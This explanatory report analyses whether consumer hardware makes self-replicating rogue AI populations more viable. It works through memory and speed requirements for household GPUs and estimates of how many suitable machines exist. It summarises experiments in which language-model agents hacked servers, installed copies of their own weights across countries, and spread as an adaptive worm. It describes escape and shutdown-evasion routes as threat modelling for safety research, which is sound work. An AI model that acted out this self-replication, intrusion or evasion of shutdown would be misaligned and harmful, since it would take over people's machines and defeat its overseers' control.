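# Does the ability to run on consumer hardware make rogue AI populations more viable?

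## What is a rogue AI population, and why would it matter where it runs?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator or anyone else. A rogue AI population is a large number of running copies of such a system that maintain themselves and make more copies. Since 2023, people who test AI models for dangerous abilities have studied whether this could happen, mostly by checking whether a model can earn money, get hold of computers and install itself on them. This is a worry because the usual remedy for a misbehaving program is to turn it off, which gets harder as the copies multiply and spread to more places.

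In most of the early work, the copies run on rented servers in datacenters. A newer argument concerns consumer hardware, meaning machines that households buy, such as gaming PCs, laptops, phones and TV boxes. Models of a given size keep getting better, and if a capable one can run on consumer hardware, the argument goes, then a rogue population needs no datacenter, and the companies that own datacenters can no longer shut it down.

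### What a copy consists of

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, whose values developers set by training. The file is called the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and weights of about 119 gigabytes. To produce output, a computer has to load the weights into memory and run a long calculation for every token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. This process, called inference, runs on a chip in a building, uses electricity that somebody pays for, and stops if the power is cut. Every copy of a model therefore needs a host, meaning a machine that runs all or part of it.

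A model that only produces text needs a harness (called scaffolding in older papers) to rent a server or move a file. The harness is ordinary software wrapped around the model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the model writes down its next action, the software carries it out, and the outcome is added to the text the model reads before choosing again. Self-replication means an AI system setting up a working copy of itself on another machine. Air and colleagues count three parts to copy: the weights, the harness and the prompt that gives the agent its instructions.

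It matters a lot where a model's weights are stored. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested ran their harness on one computer and sent every request to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers held the weights. An agent like that could copy its harness a thousand times, but every copy would still depend on the company being willing to answer its requests. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, remove that dependence. Once a replica in Air and colleagues' experiments had the weights and ran its own inference, it needed nothing further from outside.

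### From "autonomous replication and adaptation" to rogue replication

The concern got its first technical name from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that used to call itself ARC Evals. METR proposed the idea in July 2023, by the account in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), and the paper by Kinniment and colleagues followed that December. They called it "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these on its own:

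- make money, for example through freelance work or crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognize that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off the list. They did not require that a system be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or a theft. The omission also makes the threshold suitable for open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

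They cared about the number of copies because testers usually judge a model by watching one copy for a short time, such as an afternoon. If the system can multiply outside human control, testers have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Those copies might spend their earnings on more copies, fine-tune themselves or train better successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do real damage at that scale.

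In 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks that the researchers considered easier than ARA. One was to set up GPT-J, a small open model, on a rented Amazon server, using an account the testers supplied. Human overseers overrode the models' refusals because the aim was to measure ability. The agents finished only the easiest tasks, and the researchers judged them far from capable of ARA but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation. The tested models are long out of date, and by May 2026 Air and colleagues had gotten open-weight models to copy themselves between GPU servers in a laboratory.

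In November 2024 METR moved from the list of abilities to a scenario, which it called the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In the scenario, a model gets loose and obtains computing power, either by paying for it or by taking it. METR estimated how much money and hardware might be within reach. The model uses that power to run more copies of itself, which evade attempts to shut them down and at some point do serious harm.

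The ability to run on consumer hardware matters mainly for the middle steps of this chain, finding computers and surviving attempts at shutdown. It does little to help a closed model escape from its developer. It may even reduce the harm a rogue population could do, since a household machine can run only a smaller model.

Air and colleagues distinguish two ways the chain can begin. A person can deliberately release a self-copying agent, or an AI system can start copying itself on its own initiative. They see extra barriers in the second case and note that the UK AI Security Institute reports no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. But if a person releases such an agent and then can't recall it, the result is still a rogue population, so viability doesn't depend on whether any model starts copying itself unprompted.

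### How AI companies have treated self-replication

For a while, company safety policies treated self-replication as a trigger for extra safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, listed autonomous replication among the capability thresholds for ASL-3, a stricter tier of security and deployment safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 (October 2024) reduced it to a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped it from those thresholds altogether. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, so this was one change among many.

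None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, covers self-replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and one concerns automated research. The fourth, which is closest to the subject of this report, covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind AI working inside AI companies, which is a rather different problem from a copy running on a stranger's gaming PC. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as the first threat under autonomy.

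OpenAI made a similar move in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* placed autonomous replication and adaptation in a new group of "Research Categories", for abilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. In practice, as Air and colleagues point out, autonomous replication and adaptation no longer holds up a release. Some related abilities still can, including skill at breaking into computers, which is one part of the rogue scenario. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, under the same framework, in a forthcoming model. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control among the risks for which it sets tiers.

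In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the downgrade. He argued that a company that defends only against moves it can lay out in detail is bound to fail, and singled out autonomous replication as a case where this applies. The timing gives his objection some force. Measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to UK AI Security Institute figures that Air and colleagues cite, and the two companies loosened their rules over roughly the same period.

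Still, these rules could not settle the household case, because they govern only what Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models. The models that transferred their own weights in the 2026 experiments came from the Qwen family, which anyone can download. No company controls who runs models like that, so any control has to come later, from whoever owns the machines.

### Why datacenters looked like the weak point

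A rogue copy in a datacenter depends on the company that owns the hardware. A small number of companies own most of the large sites. They know who their customers are, bill them, can see unusual activity on their machines, and can disconnect a customer in minutes. Getting access is also difficult. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists identity checks as one of the few obstacles that models of that time still failed to get past, along with realistic security measures and the difficulty of keeping a copy running reliably.

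A rogue population that runs in datacenters may still be hard to shut down. In the *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, rogue copies become so numerous that removing them all would mean closing most datacenters. No government can accept that, so governments build systems to monitor computing and target the most harmful copies first. Air and colleagues write that once an agent starts replicating beyond the infrastructure it was launched on, "there is no single off switch". In their demonstration, a model spread across servers from three cloud providers on three continents without using any household machines.

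Part of the difficulty of containment therefore comes from the population being spread out, whatever machines it runs on. Household machines would also change who the owners are. Thousands of families can't call each other the way three cloud providers can, and most of them don't know what their computer is doing at night and have no billing record that would show them. Air and colleagues expect containment to become "much harder" once self-replication reaches cheap hardware, but this is a forecast, since their experiments ran on datacenter chips.

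### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for household machines has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable model fits on consumer hardware.
2. Consumer machines are numerous and poorly guarded.
3. No central party can switch them off.
4. A model that fits on such a machine can do everything that persistence requires.
5. Therefore a rogue AI population is more viable than it would be if it needed datacenters.

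The argument holds only if a "capable" model that fits on a gaming PC can also keep itself going for months without help. That includes restarting after failures, finding new hosts, setting up copies that work, and changing course when something stops working. A model may write decent code and still be very bad at this. Of the four abilities on the ARA list, making money is the one a population might do without, if it takes over machines instead of renting them. That possibility is a large part of the household route's appeal, but it is also one of the most doubtful things about it.

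A similar mistake can happen when counting machines. A great many home devices are poorly secured, and a fair number of home computers have enough memory to run a good model, but these are not necessarily the same devices. A neglected TV box, for example, may be easy to break into but have too little memory to run the model.

The claim about switching off is the easiest to accept, at least in its narrow form, because nobody owns all the world's home computers. But various parties have some control over these computers, including their owners, internet providers and operating system makers.

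### Persisting, growing and doing harm

"Viable" has a definite meaning in what follows: a population is viable if it can replace lost copies at least as fast as it loses them, over months. Suppose there are *N* copies. Each month a fraction *d* of them disappears, and each copy sets up, on average, *b* new working ones. A month later the population is

*N* × (1 + *b* − *d*)

and it holds steady or grows as long as *b* is at least as large as *d*. To take invented numbers, a population of 10,000 that loses 30% of its copies a month has to create 3,000 working replacements in that month, so the average copy must succeed about once every three and a third months. Supporters of the household argument expect consumer machines to lower *d*, since no landlord evicts anyone, and to raise *b*, since there are so many machines to take. But a weaker model sets up fewer working copies, and people wipe,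 replace and unplug their computers. Which effect wins is an empirical matter.

Knowing whether a population is viable would not settle whether it can grow or do serious harm. Growth requires *b* to stay above *d* while the easy machines run out and defenders start to pay attention. Harm depends on what the copies can do and how much computing power they have between them. A few hundred copies might therefore survive for years and achieve little, while a population that defenders wipe out within a week could do great damage before then.

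Writers on the subject often conflate these. Grey and Segerie go from reliable replication to a permanent loss of human control within a paragraph. They connect the two through selection, arguing that copies that hide better or earn more will outcompete the rest, so traits that help copies survive will become more common. This is reasonable, but selection requires copies that differ. Copies of a weights file are identical, so the differences would have to come from the harness, the instructions or later fine-tuning. The population would also have to last long enough for those differences to matter, so it would already have to be viable.

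## What hardware does a capable model need?

Whether consumer hardware can run a capable model depends mostly on whether it has enough memory to hold the weights and can read them fast enough to produce tokens at a useful rate. At the end of 2026, a gaming PC with an expensive graphics card can run a mid-ranking model well, but it can't run the strongest open-weight models at a practical speed. Most gaming PCs don't have a card that good.

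### Memory

The weights of a model take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

since there are eight bits in a byte. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters (27B) takes 54 GB. Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the usual choice for home use, the 27B model shrinks to 13.5 GB and a 122B model to 61 GB. The 119 GB file that Air and colleagues used for their 122B model works out at about 8 bits per parameter.

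4-bit files are a little larger than the formula predicts, because they also hold scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, which puts the 27B model at 14.6 GB. The host also needs memory for the text the model is processing and for the software that runs the model.

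Household machines differ enormously in how much memory they can offer. These are typical figures:

| Machine | Memory | 27B model at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 122B model at 4 bits (61 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range gaming graphics card | 8–16 GB | Only at 16 GB, with almost no room to work | No |
| Top gaming graphics card | 24–32 GB | Yes | No |
| Laptop with shared memory | 16–128 GB | Yes, from about 24 GB | Only at the top of the range |
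| Phone | 6–16 GB | No | No |
| Cheap TV box | 1–4 GB | No | No |

A graphics card has its own fast memory, separate from the computer's main memory. In a laptop with shared memory, such as a recent MacBook, the processor and the graphics chip use the same pool. A well-equipped laptop of this kind can therefore hold a bigger model than the best gaming card, although it reads the weights more slowly. Phones can run much smaller models. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with about 4B parameters, runs entirely on a phone, according to the investor Tunguz. A TV box with 2 GB of memory also has to run its operating system, so it has room for a model of perhaps 1B or 2B parameters.

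Air and colleagues ran their experiments on datacenter chips. The 27B and 35B models ran on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory, two and a half times as much as the largest gaming card has, and the 122B model ran on two 80 GB H100s. The 27B model would fit on a gaming card if compressed to 4 bits, but the experiments don't show whether it would have done as well in that form.

### What quantization and long contexts cost

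Reducing a model from 16 bits per parameter to 4 usually hurts its performance little, so hobbyists have settled on 4 bits. Going lower hurts it more. *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (Bartlett, 2026) tests a version of the 27B model Qwen3.8 compressed to 7.2 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. This version fits on a 12 GB RTX 3060, a card that sells used for about $300. On a 47-item test, it got 12 items right, against 19 for the 4-bit version, and the whole loss came from one field that it got wrong in the same way every time. One small test is weak evidence, but a consistent error would be awkward for a rogue population because every copy of the same file would make it.

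Long contexts also take memory. The context is the text a model is processing, including its instructions, its own earlier output and, for an agent, the results of every command it has run. The host keeps intermediate results in a cache to avoid reprocessing all of this text for each new token, and the cache grows with the length of the text. For a conventional design, Epoch AI estimates that the cache takes about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens and about 16 GB for 20,000, and allows another 2 GB for software.

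With an 8,000-token context, a 24 GB card can hold a model of about 27B parameters, and a 32 GB card can hold one of about 40B. With a 20,000-token context, the same calculation gives only about 11B for the smaller card and 25B for the larger. Eight thousand tokens is around 6,000 words, and an agent that reads log files and error messages can fill that quickly.

Newer designs need a smaller cache for long inputs. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on December 4, 2026, uses a form of attention that reduces it, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*. Epoch AI's cache figures are therefore somewhat high for the latest models, and a consumer graphics card can probably handle longer contexts than they imply.

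### Speed

To produce one token, the chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory once. Its speed for a single user therefore has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory in a second. A high-end gaming card reads about 1,000 GB per second. With a 27B model at 4 bits, the card has to read 13.5 GB for each token, so it can't exceed about 74 tokens per second.

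That calculation assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. It still needs memory for all its parameters, but its speed depends on how many are active. With 4B active parameters at 4 bits, the card reads 2 GB per token and the ceiling rises to 500 tokens per second. Model names often give both numbers. For example, Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35B parameters, of which 3B are active.

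Actual speeds are lower. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) lists 30 to 40 tokens per second for the dense Qwen 3.6 27B at 4 bits on an RTX 4090, which has roughly the bandwidth in the example. That is about half the ceiling. The mixture-of-experts models fall much further short. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B reaches 100 to 120 tokens per second, compared with a ceiling of more than 600, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B reaches 40 to 50. Part of the shortfall comes from the cache, which the chip must also read for every token, and part from software, which Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* identifies as a severe bottleneck. Better software can therefore raise speeds on the same hardware. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports a higher speed, about 200 tokens per second, from a 26B model with 3B active parameters on two older gaming cards.

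The formula predicts relative speeds more accurately. Bartlett's compressed model used about half as much memory as the 4-bit version and ran 1.8 times as fast.

At 35 tokens per second, a model writes several times faster than a person reads, but current models write a great deal before they finish a task. *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B used an average of 110,000 output tokens per test task. One such task takes about 50 minutes at 35 tokens per second. A basic laptop with a bandwidth of 100 GB per second would need more than four hours, even if it reached its ceiling of 7 tokens per second. So a household copy of a dense 27B model can work continuously, but slowly. Mixture-of-experts models suit laptops much better, since a model with 3B active parameters at 4 bits needs to read only 1.5 GB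 per token.

### How far household models trail the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the performance of the best AI models takes 6 to 12 months to become available on one consumer graphics card that cost under $2,500.

To measure the lag, Epoch AI worked out the largest model that would fit entirely in the memory of the best gaming card available at the time, at 4-bit precision and with an 8,000-token context. The limit was 28B parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40B for its successor, the RTX 5090. Epoch AI picked the best open models under the limit at each date and fitted a straight line to their scores over time. It fitted another line to the best models of any size, open or closed. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines.

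The lag between frontier models and models that run on household hardware was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and the 32B model EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% the following July. The lag was 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers academic knowledge more broadly, and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. It was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Household models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

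The estimate may overstate how capable small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Three of the four measures, two exams and a popularity vote on chat answers, don't test whether a model can operate a computer for hours. The 8,000-token context is also short for an agent. However, the estimate requires all of a model's weights to fit on the card, which disadvantages mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI expects that relaxing this rule would shorten the lag modestly.

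The estimate is more than a year old, and none of the ten entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 updates it. The closest available figures cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October it put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. Models that fit on one graphics card are a subset of open-weight models, so they must trail by at least as much.

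The measured lag of open models also depends a lot on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

Household-sized models similarly lost ground when a benchmark changed in the second half of 2026. In June, GLM-5.2, a 744B-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, led all open-weight models with 51 points on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. By August, Qwen3.8 27B, a model less than a twenty-seventh of that size, had scored 52 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). By those scores, a gaming PC was two months behind the best open models. Then, in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with version 5, which draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or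 answers. On version 5, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, the best models with published weights score 32 or 33, and the closed leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58. The new tests are also harder, so secrecy can't explain the whole change. But a lag of 6 to 12 months looks too short for the kind of work the new index measures, much of which involves agents completing long tasks.

### Which models lead, and how big they are

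Qwen4-35B-A3B is currently the strongest open-weight model of household size. It scores 25 on version 5, five points above its nearest rivals, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Qwen3.8 27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Inkling 2 Mini tie for second place at 20. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) notes that Alibaba designed the model to run on users' own machines.

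Whether the leader meets Epoch AI's 40B limit depends on which parameters are counted. It has 35B main parameters, about 20B in a table of embeddings that represent short runs of text, and 2B for predicting several tokens at once. The total is about 57B, or 28.5 GB at 4 bits. 智东西's headline says the model runs in 18 GB, which is about what the main parameters alone take up. The model looks up only a few entries in the embedding table at a time, so the table can probably be kept in ordinary memory without slowing the model much.

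| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 2.8B | 7.5 GB | 11 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26B | 3B | 13 GB | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 27B | 13.5 GB | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | 33B | 16.5 GB | 20 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35B (57B with extras) | 3B | 17.5 GB (28.5 GB) | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552B | 16B | 276 GB | 33 |
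| GLM-5.2 | 744B | 40B | 372 GB | 51 on the older v4.1 |

The three models at 20 points have different strengths. Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 30% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working at a command line, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8 27B, but it is worse at office work and coding. Inkling 2 Mini is fast, but Botmonster Tech reports that in the first independent test of real coding work, the model read the code and never edited a file. Models that fit on smaller machines are clearly less capable. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which would fit on many ordinary graphics cards, scores 11 points in Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026).

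The models at the other end of the table are far too large for a gaming PC. GLM-5.2 has 744B parameters and uses 40B of them per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). At 4 bits, its weights would fill twelve RTX 5090s, with little room left over. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need nine. Outsiders can't run the closed models that lead the index on their own hardware, because only the companies have the weights.

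A determined owner can get around the limit by putting most of the model in the computer's main memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test that ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a single RTX 4090 and a very large amount of main memory. It gives the model's size as 748B parameters, while Artificial Analysis gives 552B. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes roughly 280 to 370 GB of memory, depending on which size is correct, while a typical home PC has 16 to 64 GB. This setup is also slow. If a desktop reads its main memory at 80 GB per second, a model with 16B active parameters at 4 bits can generate at most 10 tokens per second. Some people may well have such a machine at home, but too few do to support a population of rogue AIs.

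The engineer Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months.

### How many suitable machines exist

Nobody has counted the home computers that could run a leading 27B or 35B model. The best evidence is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs the Steam game store. The survey is voluntary and gives percentages but no totals, as tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* explains.

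In July 2026, 25.9% of the systems in the Steam Hardware Survey had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8 GB, making 16 GB the most common amount for the first time. Most Steam users still have less than 16 GB, as TweakTown points out, although Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* calls machines with 16 GB the new majority.

Even the 25.9% may be too high. HotHardware suspects a quirk in how Steam gathers the data, because the most common individual cards are older or cheaper ones. The RTX 3060, with 12 GB, leads at 3.88%, and a laptop version of the RTX 4060, with 8 GB, comes next. The survey also includes graphics chips that use the computer's main memory, which probably explains why Club386 reports growth in a 64 GB group when no gaming card has 64 GB.

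Valve reported about 132 million monthly Steam users for 2021. Steam has grown since, so applying these shares to that total gives a cautious estimate of the number of machines. By this estimate, about 34 million have 16 GB of graphics memory, and fewer than 66 million have 16 GB or more, since most users have less.

But 16 GB isn't really enough for the leading models. A 16 GB card has room for a model of about 12B, using Epoch AI's allowances for context and software. It can run a larger model by moving part of it into main memory, though this slows it down, and it works best with mixture-of-experts models. Running a 27B or 35B model comfortably takes 24 GB or more. Each percentage point of the survey represents about 1.3 million machines, so if cards of that size made up 3% to 5% of the total, which is a guess, there would be 4 to 7 million of them.

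Steam misses some suitable computers, particularly Macs with a lot of shared memory whose owners don't play games. Including them might double the strict count, though that is another guess. A fair estimate is that several million to the low tens of millions of machines could run a model near the top of the household class, and several tens of millions more could run one slowly or run a weaker model. These numbers may grow slowly for a while because a memory shortage is raising the price of graphics cards, especially those with more than 8 GB.

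Weak devices are hundreds of times more numerous. Industry estimates put the number of connected gadgets, such as cameras, routers, TV boxes and smart appliances, at around 20 billion, and there are also billions of phones. Nearly all the gadgets have less memory than a 4B model needs. A million TV boxes with 2 GB each have as much total memory as 62,500 graphics cards with 32 GB each, but none of the boxes can hold a 27B model, and splitting a model across many of them would mean passing data over home internet connections for every token.

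## What have tests of AI copying itself between GPU servers shown?

A machine with enough memory is useful to a rogue population only if a model can get onto it and start a working copy there. In 2025 researchers found that open-weight models could install themselves on a second machine if somebody gave them access to it. By mid-2026 such models could also break into the second machine themselves if it was poorly protected. All of these tests ran on professional hardware that few households own.

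### Early tests gave the models access

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 open-weight models. Each model ran in the same harness and had ten attempts to install itself on a second machine. The researchers supplied the credentials for requesting that machine, which had an 80 GB datacenter GPU, so the model didn't have to break in. They made the task harder by leaving some necessary software off the installation list. Models with more than 30B parameters had two hours, and the rest had 40 minutes. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and its harness were running at the end and answered a greeting.

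Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Mistral-Large, with 123B parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B did best, each succeeding in seven of ten attempts. The most relevant result for household machines came from Qwen2.5-14B, whose weights take up about 7 GB at 4 bits. The paper's results section gives it a success rate of 30%, or three successes in ten attempts, but the introduction gives 10%, or one success, for a model with 14B parameters. Either way, a model released in September 2024 and small enough for an ordinary gaming card could sometimes do the copying step.

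More capable models tended to succeed more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, was 0.69, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. The Fudan researchers argued from their results that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found little risk in similar tests of their own models, had failed to bring out what those models could do. The researchers also saw some successes in harder versions of the task, where the second machine lacked software, had a restricted network connection or was short of disk space. Such a machine is more like a household computer than a clean server is.

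RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2025, tests separate skills in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of storage, installing a model on new hardware, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, counting a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts worked. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time will more likely than not succeed at least once in ten tries. Scores for separate skills are also limited evidence of whether a model can complete the whole process. A model that gets through each of four independent steps half the time will complete all four in only about 6% of attempts.

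### Breaking in and copying in one run

Neither test required a model to break into a machine and then install itself there. In May 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested both steps together.

In the main setup, an agent ran on one simulated machine, and a second machine hosted a web application with one deliberate weakness. The researchers gave the agent one written instruction, to break into the second machine and install a copy there, and then did not intervene. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests. Across all their experiments, they did more than 1,000 runs, with 22 variants of the instruction.

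Many models refused some of the time. The researchers left those runs out of the success rates because they wanted to measure ability.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 9 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
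| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 36 runs, the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore shows how well a strong model can install a working copy, but each success left behind a weaker model that would have to make the next copy.

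Surprisingly, the 27B model beat one with more than four times as many parameters. That may be chance. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 22% to 47% for the smaller model and 10% to 33% for the larger one. The two models also used different harnesses. Still, size wasn't decisive among the open-weight models.

Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates a lot, to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 27% for Qwen3.6-27B. But refusals are a weak barrier. The models refused inconsistently, depending on how the researchers framed the task, and Air and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can remove safety training by fine-tuning.

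For most of these models, breaking into the target was easier than leaving a working copy there. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 28 runs, transferred the weights in 27 of them, and got the copied model to answer in 16. Copying usually failed because the agent ran out of context or the transfer timed out. For the open-weight models, the researchers had already split the work between two agents, one to break in and one to copy, so that neither would fill its context too soon.

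### Copies that make copies

A population needs copies that can make more copies, and Air and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, then had that copy attack a new target with a different weakness. It succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). They repeated the procedure with a copy from the second round, which succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which it did not refuse (6%). Each round began with a working copy, so these figures are the chance of completing one more step, not a whole chain.

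The second test was a continuous chain of copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate. The researchers had also set up each machine in advance so that the agent could reach the next target under a known name.

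A copy can make up for a 6% success rate by trying repeatedly. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. At one attempt an hour, a copy that never runs out of targets would make a new copy about every 17 hours on average, or 43 in a month. To stay the same size, a population that loses 30% of its copies a month needs each copy to make only 0.3 new ones in that time on average, which means finding five such targets.

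The viability of rogue AI populations would then depend on how many targets like these exist, which the experiments did not measure. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable machines with a suitable graphics card. Only a small fraction of servers on the internet have such a card.

### A worm on a mixed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test that came closer to the problem of choosing targets. A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once owners repair the flaws it relies on. The researchers built one that uses a language model to work out a different approach for each machine.

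Their test network imitated a small company's. Its 33 virtual machines included servers, workstations and simple connected devices, and ran a mix of Linux and Windows. The researchers released one copy of the worm, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. They used an open-weight model from 2025, which they did not name, and changed it only by compressing it to fit on a single 80 GB card. They put most of their effort into the harness, which gave the model technical information it lacked and split its reasoning into small, specialized steps. They argue that earlier studies underestimated small models because those studies used simpler harnesses.

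After a week, the worm had taken control of an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and was running copies of itself on an average of 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the first figure as 73.8%, so Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, reports nearly three-quarters. However, 73.8% is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified, rather than by the number of machines. The worm reached an average of five generations, each copied from the one before.

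The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, succeeded in 44% of its attempts to gain full control, and started a new copy in 88% of cases once it had control. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter about AI research, gives roughly 80%, 53% and 88% for the same study. The middle figure differs because the paper also reports averages of 52% and 55%, for two kinds of weakness, that count every machine equally. The rate per attempt is lower, at 44%, because many of the failed attempts were on difficult machines. The lower figure better indicates how much work each new copy takes.

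The 88% is for copying the harness alone, with the help of purpose-built tools. The model made frequent errors when it wrote its own installation commands, so the researchers built tools that packaged and launched the new copy, and the model only had to deal with what went wrong. The researchers did not have enough cards to run many networks at once, so all the copies shared a pool of GPUs that they provided. In a separate test on machines with their own cards, the model itself was installed successfully in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.6-27B had no purpose-built tools and got a copy running in 57% of the cases where it had control of the target.

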